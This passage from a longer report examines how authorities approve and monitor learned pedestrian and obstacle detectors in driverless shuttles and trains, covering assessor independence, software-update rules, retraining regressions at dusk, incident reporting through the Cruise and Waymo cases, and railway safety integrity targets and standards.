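Testing companies also have a conflict of interest, because the maker is their customer. In the article by James, a TÜV SÜD manager calls makers "our customers", offers them the company's expertise in development as well as approval, and speaks of contributing to "fast market success". A technical service that often asks difficult questions about labels may lose the next contract to one that asks fewer. If the detector later misses a pedestrian, most of the harm falls on that person, who had no part in choosing the assessor.

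Under the European Union's type-approval regulation, a technical service must be free of financial pressure that might influence its judgement, and neither its management nor its assessors may design, make, supply or maintain what they assess. It must normally carry liability insurance, and a company that depends mainly on its reputation has reason to protect it. But advice during development is hard to classify. A technical service saves everyone time if it tells the shuttle's maker early on that more data from encounters at dusk will be needed, but if it helps to devise the data collection plan and then assesses that plan, it comes close to assessing its own work. The regulation forbids approval authorities to sell consultancy services, but its article on the independence of technical services contains no equally clear ban.

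Changing who pays assessors would protect their independence better than further declarations of it. The authority could choose the technical service and pay it from a fee charged to every applicant, so that the assessor's next contract would not depend on satisfying the maker. In 2016, after Volkswagen's emissions scandal, the European Commission proposed changing how technical services are paid, to avoid financial links with makers. Fees would also be better than general taxation, because the makers that submit the most complicated systems could pay the most.

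The same overlap of interests exists in a milder form in the body that will discuss how to apply Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its co-secretaries are the TÜV Association and OICA, which represent the assessors and the manufacturers they assess. Canada, France and Japan chair the body, and the secretariat does not make the decisions. Still, pedestrians and transport operators have no comparable position.

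### When the maker chooses the authority

The maker also chooses which country examines its vehicle, and the other countries that apply the regulation generally have to accept the result. Suppose four authorities in five would notice that the shuttle's test data share the training data's errors. If makers chose at random, a flawed detector would pass one time in five. A maker that knew which authority lacked the expertise could get the detector approved every time. A maker could also choose that authority without intending to exploit its weakness, because an authority that asks fewer questions will be faster and cheaper.

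A maker may choose an authority because its staff understand the technology, not because it is lenient, and the RDW spent a year and a half on Tesla's system. The risk is that no one checks the choice. Under an amendment to Regulation 157 proposed in April 2026, the authority would have to give its counterparts in the countries where the system can be active at least 30 days' notice before granting approval, and they could comment (UNECE's *UN R157* (2026)). The cybersecurity regulation already has a similar 14-day procedure, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that authorities must repeat it whenever they update their assessment methods or criteria.

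Advance notice would make a careless approval more embarrassing. It might also expose a weak dataset, depending on what the approving authority sends and who reads it. A Norwegian official who received only a short description of the system and its ODD could ask how it handles snow, but would know too little about the data to question its labels. Thirty days is also little time for an authority that has no specialist, and Britain reads Regulation 185 as not requiring one.

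### Shared experts, training and independent data

Few countries will receive enough applications to keep a team of machine-learning specialists busy, so it makes sense for countries to share specialists. EU law already has a model for this. When an authority itself assesses a new technical service, representatives of at least two other member states and the Commission join it. A similar team could examine the learned components in an application for a driverless vehicle. The receiving countries would then have some of their own people on the team, which would build more trust than a 30-day notice. The obstacle is confidentiality, because makers already restrict what one authority may disclose and would have to open their data to several.

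The British idea of approving a driving system as a separate technical unit would also save scarce expertise, because one good team could examine the shared part for every vehicle maker that installs it.

Training is slower but unavoidable. WP.29 could begin by adding ISO/PAS 8800 to the auditor clauses, which would at least make the requirement visible and give authorities a reason to budget for courses. It should not expect too much from certificates, because a week's course can teach an auditor that label quality matters, but recognising a suspicious result usually takes practice with real data. Secondments to a research laboratory, or having every new examiner train a small detector and then try to break it, would probably teach more. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) is meant to get authorities and inspection bodies to apply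 Regulation 185 in the same way. Common guidance can make inexperienced examiners consistent with one another, but they would still need practice.

The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would reduce the need for specialists, because authorities already have people who audit manufacturers' processes. But such an audit would probably not reveal that the labelling network and the people correcting it both missed the crouching man.

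Independent test data would help most, because it relies least on an examiner's ability to find flaws in an argument. Suppose the authority records 600 encounters on the shuttle's street with the shuttle's own camera, and its own staff label them with the help of laser scans. If the maker claims one miss in 5,000 but overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing, and the true rate is one in 192, the authority has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. With a detector that just meets the limit of one in 3,650, that chance is only 15 per cent. One miss would therefore be a strong reason to examine the maker's labels before going further, though it would not prove the detector unsafe.

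Such a set of recordings is far too small to prove that the detector meets its limit. The odds also hold only if the encounters are independent and include the same mix of people as the street. A specialist has to design the collection, and the authority has to replace the recordings as makers learn what is in them. But one specialist could do the design work for several authorities, and an examiner without a background in machine learning could then run the test and count the misses.

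## Retraining, software updates and monitoring after approval

An approval covers the detector that the authority examined, but the shuttle's maker will soon want to replace that detector because new kinds of scooter appear on the route and engineers find pedestrians that the network missed. Each time the maker retrains the network, someone has to decide whether the old certificate still covers the vehicle.

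### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs software updates for cars, goods vehicles, trailers and tractors. It covers updates made by cable in a workshop as well as over the air, according to *UNECE R156*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, describes the aim as software that "is and stays compliant" with the type approval.

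The maker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to plan, check, record and deliver updates. It must then assess whether each update affects an approved system. This means checking whether entries in the approval documents would need changing, whether the earlier test results would still cover the vehicle, and whether the update adds or alters functions. If the update affects the approval, the maker must go back to the authority before releasing it.

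Under the EU's general type-approval regulation, the authority issues a "revision" if the documents change but no test needs repeating, and an "extension" if further inspections or tests are necessary. A change that creates a different type of vehicle needs a new approval.

Each approved system also has a software identification number, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, from the testing company UL, gives the example of steering, which falls under Regulation 79, so its number begins with "RX79". The EU's rules on driverless vehicles have their own version, the R2022/1426SWIN. If the vehicle does not store the number, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority.

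UL describes the number as unique to each software version, but Regulation 156 requires a new one only when a change leads to an extension or a new approval. Two detectors with different weights can therefore have the same number if the maker judged the retraining irrelevant to the approval. After a collision, investigators would need the maker's register to identify the weights the shuttle was using. The maker could avoid this by storing a digital fingerprint of the weights file in the vehicle's log.

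UN experts are still working on this part of the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 a working group was discussing how to apply the numbers across UN regulations. The group behind UN Regulation 185 has listed "system updates and thresholds" as later work.

### Why the test is hard to apply to a network

If an engineer changes the sound of the shuttle's door chime, she can trace which parts of the program use the changed code, find that the brakes do not, and record that the braking approval is unaffected. If she retrains the detector with 2,000 images of people on scooters, nearly all the weights may shift slightly. The score for a woman in a dark raincoat could drop from 0.52 to 0.47, below the braking threshold, although none of the new images shows a raincoat. Nobody can tell from the weights which pedestrians' scores will fall below the threshold, so the maker must test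 the detector again to determine whether the update affects the approval, as Regulation 156 requires.

On a strict reading of the European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles, makers should report every retraining to the authority, because the information document must describe the validation results and their uncertainty, and a retrained detector has new results. A maker could argue that a brief summary remains true as long as the new detector meets the same acceptance criteria. The regulation is clearer about sensors. The maker must notify the authority of changes to them, and the changes are subject to further assessment. The regulation doesn't address network weights as directly, so replacing the camera is more certain to trigger an examination than replacing the network that processes its images.

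According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the expert from the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. That leaves open how much testing each new version needs.

### A better detector that is worse at dusk

Suppose the shuttle's maker retrains its detector and runs the old and new versions on the same 73,000 (an illustrative figure) recorded encounters with pedestrians.

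| Light | Encounters | Missed by the old detector | Missed by the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 69,350 | 17 | 3 |
| Dusk | 3,650 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 73,000 | 18 | 12 |

The new detector misses a third fewer people overall, one in 6,083 compared with one in 4,056. Both rates are within the limit of one in 3,650 in the shuttle's safety case. At dusk, however, it misses about one person in 406.

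Suppose the new detector missed the same person at dusk as the old one, plus eight others whom the old one detected. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the two were equally good at dusk, each of those eight people would be as likely to be missed by the old detector as by the new one, and the probability that the new detector would miss all eight is 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. This calculation assumes that the maker decided to check dusk before the test. If it had searched 40 conditions for the worst result, the chance of finding one this lopsided by luck would be up to about 15 per cent. The maker should therefore list the conditions before the test and check any surprising result on fresh recordings.

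The overall improvement also depends on the season. Dusk accounts for 5 per cent of the recordings, but in December it might account for a quarter of encounters during the shuttle's hours of service. The old detector would then miss one person in about 3,960, and the new one would miss one in 1,540, which is well outside the limit. The new detector is worse overall whenever dusk accounts for more than about 8 per cent of encounters.

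The maker should not release this version for use at dusk. The EU regulation requires it to show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so better results at noon cannot make up for misses at dusk. The maker could collect more images at dusk and retrain again. It would then need new recordings for the final test, because its engineers have already studied the nine misses. To show that the system meets the limit at dusk, it would need 10,950 dusk encounters without a miss, the same number as before.

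The maker could also use the new detector in daylight and the old one at dusk, with the light sensor switching between them. On these recordings the combination misses only four people. But the maker would have to test the switching, including when a cloud passes, and ask for an extension of the approval because the system's design has changed.

The authority should treat the retrained detector as an extension and ask for both versions' results in each condition. It should also run the new detector on its own recordings. If these included 600 encounters at dusk, the authority would have a 77 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss, which might be its only warning if the maker had submitted only the totals.

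Waiting for a better version would add little risk in this case. A fleet of 100 shuttles with one encounter each per day has 36,500 encounters a year, in which the old detector misses nine people and the new one six. A three-month delay would therefore add less than one miss, and the laser scanner would probably stop the shuttle anyway. If the old detector had a serious defect, the same delay could be much more dangerous.

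### Continuous learning

The maker of a frozen model can collect data from its whole fleet, retrain one detector centrally, test it and send the same file to every shuttle. If the network learns continuously instead, it keeps changing after it enters service, possibly in each vehicle separately. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), the expert from CLEPA, the parts suppliers' association, named learning in individual vehicles as a problem for regulators to address.

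Type approval assumes that every unit matches the tested sample. If 1,500 shuttles each updated their detectors every night, the fleet would produce 547,500 different detectors a year, more than any authority could examine. Two shuttles of the same type might react differently to the same child. A shuttle could also lose abilities it had when tested. For example, three months of summer images might make it worse at recognising people in winter coats.

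A vehicle that retrains its own detector has no reliable source of correct labels. If it uses the detector's output as labels, the detector learns to ignore the people it already misses. Central retraining can repeat this mistake, but people can check the labels and test the retrained detector before vehicles use it on the road. At the UN session in 2022, the expert from the International Telecommunication Union stressed that developers would need to freeze and test AI software before deploying it.

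Only one sentence in the EU regulation mentions continuous learning, and it requires makers that use such algorithms to "document the data processing". The European Commission's March 2026 amendment did not change this sentence, whereas EU machinery law has provisions on "self-evolving" behaviour. Makers must still meet the performance requirements and Regulation 156, which together probably rule out a pedestrian detector that modifies itself between journeys. They leave more room for narrow adjustments, such as a camera that corrects its own mounting angle by up to half a degree, because the maker can test the full range in advance.

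### What the maker must report, and to whom

Tests before approval cannot find every weakness, so the maker must also watch how its vehicles perform. The EU regulation distinguishes between monitoring (collecting data on safety in use) and reporting (sending results to the authorities).

| What the maker reports | Deadline | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Critical occurrences: collisions while the system is engaged that cause an injury needing medical assistance, damage above a threshold or an airbag deployment | "Without delay" | Approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission |
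| Occurrences the maker needs to remedy, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a minimal risk condition | One month | The same |
| All listed occurrences, as totals per hour or kilometre | Every year | The authority that granted the approval, which shares the report with the others |

The annual report must show that the system performs as it did in the assessment before approval. The authorities may ask for the supporting data. The manufacturer must also enable the service operator to give data to the authorities, who then have a second source if the manufacturer and operator are separate companies.

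The vehicle records events such as collisions, emergency braking and minimal risk manoeuvres, with the time, position and software identification. This log has a serious gap for a learned component because a missed detection may trigger none of these events. If the detector misses a woman and the shuttle passes 20 centimetres from her, the system neither brakes nor detects a collision. The maker would find such misses only by looking for them, for example by comparing the detector's output with the laser scanner's or by having people review a random sample of recordings.

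If the reports reveal a problem, the authority can re-examine the maker's safety management system and may have to withdraw the system's certificate. Authorities can also order corrective measures or a recall, and the authority that granted the approval can withdraw it.

Regulation 185 has a similar scheme. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required makers to report "critical and significant occurrences" and to fit vehicles with data storage. The deadlines may differ from the EU's, so an applicant should check them in Regulation 185 itself.

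The reporting rules still need work. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Britain called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent. The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for classifying occurrences, an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and explicit links from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. These links matter most, because an authority can receive excellent reports and still have no agreed point at which it must reopen the approval.

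### Cruise and the missing information

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about six metres.

Monitoring worked only to the extent that Cruise had video of the dragging within hours; the company failed to report it properly. Its staff tried to show regulators the video the next day but had connection problems, and they did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its written reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to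 pay NHTSA a penalty of 1.5 million dollars, and it later admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The EU's rules would have required Cruise to notify the authorities without delay, but that duty also relies on the company's honesty. The vehicle log is a better safeguard. It would have recorded a collision and then a minimal risk manoeuvre, with the time and position of each, so an authority that asked for it could have seen that the car moved again, though not that a person was underneath. The second source of data would have helped little, because Cruise both developed the system and ran the service.

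The case also shows a weakness in the EU's performance requirements. After an accident, the system must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is roughly what the Cruise car did. An examiner should therefore test what the shuttle does with a dummy trapped beneath it.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a software update made its driverless cars break this rule. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. That design had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified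 them as blocking the bus.

Waymo did not state in the filing whether the changed method used a neural network. The case still shows why Regulation 156's test is difficult, because engineers changed one function and a fault appeared in how the car used another. To find the fault before release, they would have had to retest how the car responded to stopped school buses, even though the update was not about school buses.

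Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a car in Georgia. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Installation finished 56 days after the first known case and 18 days after the decision, so most of the time was spent recognising the problem.

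By the time Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, all 3,067 vehicles had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by January 2026 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). One of them, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. According to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the US accident investigator (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with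 active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This shows that fixing the fault Waymo described was not enough to end the violations, though it does not prove that the fix failed, since the later period was longer and people were watching more closely. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). If that reflects how the cars behave, the company solved most of the problem about four months after it declared the remedy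 complete.

Outside observers contributed much of the evidence. The school bus in the January case had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and these work whether or not the car detects its own error. A town could check the shuttle in a similar way with a few roadside cameras at its busiest crossings.

The EU's reporting rules would have handled this case poorly. A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone has not caused a critical occurrence. The one-month deadline would apply if Waymo had changed its software to address a new and significant issue that it considered an unreasonable risk, so much would depend on the company's judgement. The remote assistant's wrong answer is even harder to fit under the rules, because the list covers interactions with remote operators only when they relate to major failures. American reporting can be faster. When a Waymo car struck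 a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed its formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

### Correcting or endangering a whole fleet

Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 13 days. No authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly, and owners of ordinary cars often ignore recall letters for months. Fleet operators can also act before they have a full remedy. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. Every affected vehicle already had an interim fix when Waymo filed the report.

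But the August release spread in the same way, and Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect. A single driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers only the children on one street.

Makers can limit this risk by sending an update to a few vehicles first, which works well for gross faults. If 15 of the shuttles receive the new detector for two weeks, they will have about 210 encounters. That trial would almost certainly expose a detector that misses one person in 20. It would probably not expose the fault at dusk, because only about ten of the encounters would happen at dusk, and the chance of a miss among them is less than 3 per cent. The maker could instead run the new detector on every shuttle without connecting it to the brakes, and review each case in which it disagrees with the old one. This takes longer but puts no pedestrian at additional risk.

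In an emergency, the maker should restrict the shuttle before replacing the detector. Within hours, it can stop the service at dusk or halve the speed, and neither measure introduces untested weights. The maker can also return quickly to the previous detector if that version doesn't have the fault and still works with the rest of the software. According to UL, makers must be able to restore the earlier state when an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement doesn't cover a dangerous detector that installs correctly, so the maker needs a separate plan for withdrawing it. The Commission's proposed recovery plan could make this a requirement.

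A retrained detector should go through the full set of tests even when the maker is in a hurry. The authority can shorten the wait by agreeing in advance on the recordings, the conditions and the limit for each, so that an extension takes days instead of months. This would preserve much of the speed that the Dutch proposal for an AI management system is meant to provide, without letting a maker replace the detector based on its procedures alone.

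## Approving learned components in trains

In the European Union, a new train needs an authorisation before it enters service, much as a new car needs type approval. Railways are more cautious than roads about learned components, even though driverless metros have run since the 1980s. Railway engineers set safety requirements as a maximum number of dangerous failures per hour, and it is very hard to show that a neural network that detects obstacles meets such a limit.

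### Who authorises a train

The applicant, usually the manufacturer, sends one application through an online portal. The EU Agency for Railways decides on trains that will run in more than one member state, after the national safety authorities concerned have checked them against the rules specific to their networks. For a train that will stay in one country, the applicant can choose between the Agency and that country's authority, such as France's EPSF. Once a type is authorised, later trains of that type need little more than the manufacturer's declaration that they conform. Metros fall outside this system, and each country has its own procedure for them.

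The authorities rely heavily on independent assessors. A notified body checks the train against the EU's common technical specifications, and a designated body checks it against national rules. An assessment body examines how the applicant identified hazards and reduced the risks. The applicant chooses and pays these bodies, so they have much the same conflict of interest as technical services for road vehicles.

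An authorisation covers the whole train, and EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that equipment containing a learned component will not be authorised separately. It gives the example of a detector that sorts camera images into no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes hard for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. For smoke it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary train. Mistaking a tree for a rock is therefore harmless, but mistaking a person in a pale coat for smoke would make the train speed up towards them. Depending on which mistakes they make, a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right 90 per cent.

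### Three ways of accepting a risk

Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 sets out the common safety method, by which applicants assess risk and assessment bodies check their work. For each hazard, the applicant can justify the remaining risk in one of three ways.

| Way of accepting the risk | What the applicant shows | Difficulty for a learned obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | The design follows recognised rules that control the hazard | No railway standard explains how to make learned perception safe |
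| Reference system | The design is as safe as a similar system with a good record in similar conditions | The obvious comparison is a human driver, whose performance few people have measured |
| Explicit risk estimation | The hazard is rare enough for its severity | The permitted rates are extremely low |

According to EPSF, applicants increasingly use the third way because so much railway technology is new. The regulation helps them by setting common targets for technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, typically one that kills several people, the applicant need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower. For a critical accident, which typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An applicant may use a less strict target if it can show that the country's existing level of safety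 will not fall.

### Why metros managed without learned perception

Railways describe automation in grades. At grade of automation 1 (GoA1), a driver controls the train, and protective equipment can intervene. At GoA2, the train starts and stops itself between stations while a driver watches the track. GoA3 trains have an attendant on board but no driver, and GoA4 trains need no staff on board.

*Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024) traces full automation back to the Port Island Line in Kobe and the VAL metro in Lille. Such metros depend on trackside equipment that communicates with the train. They run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, often with platform doors. This keeps people off the track, so the train does not have to recognise them.

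A train on an open line may encounter level crossings, falling trees and walkers taking short cuts. Boucault and colleagues at EPSF explain that autonomous trains are meant to run on existing, unmodified tracks, so they may also have to read the signals beside the line. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains in Western Australia, but on its own railway in a thinly populated region. The German research project safe.trAIn assumes in its slides (2025) that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles on open lines.

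The task is also harder than on a road because trains take longer to stop. A regional train travelling at 120 km/h that reacts in one second and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 590 metres to stop. In an image from the camera assumed for the road shuttle, an adult at that distance would be less than three pixels tall, so the train would need a telephoto lens or another kind of sensor. A human driver often cannot stop in time either, and railways have always depended mainly on keeping the track clear.

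### How rare a miss has to be

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a measure of how dependable a safety function must be. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the range of tolerable hazard rates for each level.

| Level | Tolerable hazard rate per hour and function |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The paper translates SIL 4 as one failure in 100,000 years, which is right only for the strictest end of the range. At the other end, it is one in about 11,000 years. The paper also argues that AI models, whose accuracy targets are typically 80 to 99 per cent, fall short of these rates. That is probably true, but accuracy is measured per image or object and hazard rates are measured per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how often the train meets an obstacle.

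Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and the tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the strict end of SIL 3. If *p* is the probability that the detector misses an obstacle, then

10⁻⁴ × p ≤ 10⁻⁸, so p ≤ 10⁻⁴

The detector may miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, the maker needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to show this with 95 per cent confidence. In ordinary service those encounters would take 300 million hours. A fleet of 500 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 120 years, so the maker has to stage most of the encounters or find another kind of evidence.

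The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these illustrative variations show.

| Change to the assumptions | Permitted miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| An obstacle every 1,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Half the permitted rate set aside for hardware faults | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Target of 10⁻⁹, because a boulder could derail the train | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
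| Target of 10⁻⁷, because the obstacle is one person | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The rate of encounters depends on the line, not the detector, so the same software could meet the target on a fenced line and fail it on one that runs past a school. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, safety engineers Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue for the adjustment in the third row, which counts a learned system's errors against the allowance for dangerous random failures. That allowance otherwise covers only hardware faults.

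The calculation also assumes that detecting an obstacle prevents a collision. If the detector finds a person 300 metres ahead and the train needs 590 metres to stop, the test report may record a success even though the train hits them. An applicant should count an encounter as handled only if the detector found the obstacle early enough for the train to stop, or should show separately that nothing could have prevented the collision.

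### What a second channel changes

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) concludes from the available performance data that a single channel based on neural networks cannot reach the hazard rates of SIL 3. It proposes two independent channels for a driverless freight train. A voting unit reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and if their distance estimates differ, it uses the shorter one.

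Redundancy can reduce the testing a hundredfold if the channels' errors are independent. If each channel misses one obstacle in 100, both then miss the same one only once in 10,000, and showing a miss rate of one in 100 takes only 300 encounters per channel. But the errors may overlap, as with the shuttle's detector and fog monitor. If the second channel misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first misses, the joint rate is one in 1,000, ten times the rate for independent errors.

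To test the independence directly, the maker would have to collect obstacles that the first channel missed and show that the second misses at most one in 100 of them. That takes 300 such obstacles. The first channel misses only one obstacle in 100, so finding 300 takes about 30,000 encounters, as many as a single channel would have needed. The saving therefore depends on some other reason to believe that the channels fail independently. Using a camera for one channel and a radar for the other provides a physical reason. Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest using two differently trained networks, which is less convincing if both learned from similar images.

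The voting rule also increases the number of false stops, because either channel can stop the train by mistake. Two channels that each give one false alarm in 1,000 hours would together stop a train about every 500 hours, and a stopped train delays the ones behind it.

*New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (2025), a presentation by the International Union of Railways (UIC), describes a more ambitious design. The network must output a justification for concluding that the track is free, and a separate safety controller checks it. If the check is strict enough, most of the safety argument can rest on the controller, which engineers can develop by conventional methods. The presentation suggests that this could make the highest safety levels achievable. The design is so far a proof of concept. The hard part is finding a justification that a simple program can check and that actually implies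 the track is free.

### What the software standards say

EN 50128, the railway software standard of 2011, rated "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction" as not recommended for SIL 1 to SIL 4 in its table of design techniques. The entry meant software that works out for itself how to recover from faults. The standard is often cited as having ruled out AI, but its drafters were not assessing neural networks that recognise obstacles. IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, has an entry with the same name. Milburn and Erskine (2019) report that it gives no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and advises against it at higher levels.

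EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in November 2023, although applicants could still use the older standard until 30 October 2026, according to the Austrian edition, CENELEC's *Bahnanwendungen* (2023). The new standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), rates "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as "NR" (not recommended) from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It makes no recommendation for or against their use in software at basic integrity, which is below SIL 1.

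"NR" means "positively Not Recommended", which is not a ban, but a developer that uses machine learning anyway must explain why in its quality assurance plan or a related document. If a developer uses one of the standard's approved combinations of techniques, the assessor must accept the combination and check only that the developer applied it correctly. With any other combination, the assessor "may" accept the justification, so the developer of a neural network cannot know in advance whether the assessor will accept its reasons.

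An annex gives four challenges that existing techniques, and those under development, may not be able to solve:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse
- confirming that the network has learned the right function
- coping with small changes to an image that alter the result, since a network learns correlations and not causes

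The second challenge shows why the ordinary methods fail. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, an approved set of checks includes measuring how much of the code the tests execute. In conventional software, an untested branch of the code might contain an error that appears only in fog. A typical neural network performs nearly the same calculations for every image, so testing it on one photograph of an empty track could execute almost all the code without showing how the network performs in fog.

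Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, expect the software requirements to be easy to meet, because the program only has to evaluate a fairly simple formula. In their view, the applicant would have to show separately, by analysis or statistics, that the formula gives the right answer often enough. An applicant could therefore satisfy most of EN 50716 and still have done little of the work that makes the train safe.

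The rating will probably not change soon. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from April, adds guidance on AI, including generative AI tools for software development, but no new technical requirements. Its publication is planned for April 2027, according to the standards catalogue. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it will apply to trains only through future railway rules.

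### The safe.trAIn project

The most thorough attempt at a safety case for learned perception on railways is safe.trAIn, a government-funded German project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led it, and the partners included two testing companies, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland. The partners aimed to build a safety argument for the obstacle detection of a driverless regional train on open track. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), an early paper from the project, calls safety assurance for such a train "still unsolved in general" and proposes a process in which engineers repeat development, verification and safety assessment as the model changes.

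*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) shows how part of the argument works for the project's track detector, a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. The engineers start from a list of known problems with learned components and pick those that matter most here: inaccurate labels, flaws in synthetic data and lack of robustness. They turn each problem into a goal, break the goal into verifiable requirements, and then choose measurements and countermeasures that provide the evidence. For labels, the requirement might be that when a second team draws the track edges again on 1,000 images, its edges are within a set number of pixels of the first team's.

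This gives an assessor something definite to check, which EN 50716 does not, but it works only for problems on the list. Showing that the labels are accurate also doesn't establish that the train misses at most one obstacle in 10,000, because nobody knows how much a given improvement in labelling reduces the miss rate. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), a paper by two Siemens engineers on the lessons of the project, describes the challenge as linking machine-learning techniques to the railway's requirements.

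Another partner, the university of applied sciences Hochschule Düsseldorf, developed methods for judging data quality and tracing how uncertainty spreads through the system, and validated them on a virtual test track. DIN, the German standards institute and also a partner, lists a specification of terms for AI in railway applications among the project's results.

Unusually for a research project, the assessor TÜV NORD derived test criteria from standards and similar sources, examined how effective the AI-specific measures were, and then assessed an example of a safety case. The example mostly covered machine-learning issues, so even a favourable assessment would have been far from sufficient to authorise a train. TÜV NORD was also a partner in the project whose work it assessed. That is reasonable in research, where both sides need to learn, but an authority should want a different assessor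 for the first real application.

### Europe's Rail and AutomatedTrain

Europe's Rail, the EU's partnership for railway research, has concentrated on building and testing prototypes. One of its trials tested automatic stabling, which means moving trains to their parking tracks. *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) reports that in static tests in a shunting yard, by day and in good visibility, the system detected people at about 50 to 70 metres, and other trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. Up to 100 metres, the stereo camera's distance measurements were off by less than about 10 per cent, and the laser scanner's by no more than a metre. The train slowed down for a person in the protection zone and stopped for a person on or very near the track.

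With the reaction time and braking assumed above, a train that first detects a person at 60 metres can stop in time only if it is travelling at 36 km/h or less. That is fast enough for a yard but less than a third of the regional train's speed. The trial also gave good evidence about how the train handles perception faults, though not about missed detections. When perception failed, the train applied its full service brake and did not move again until the system had recovered.

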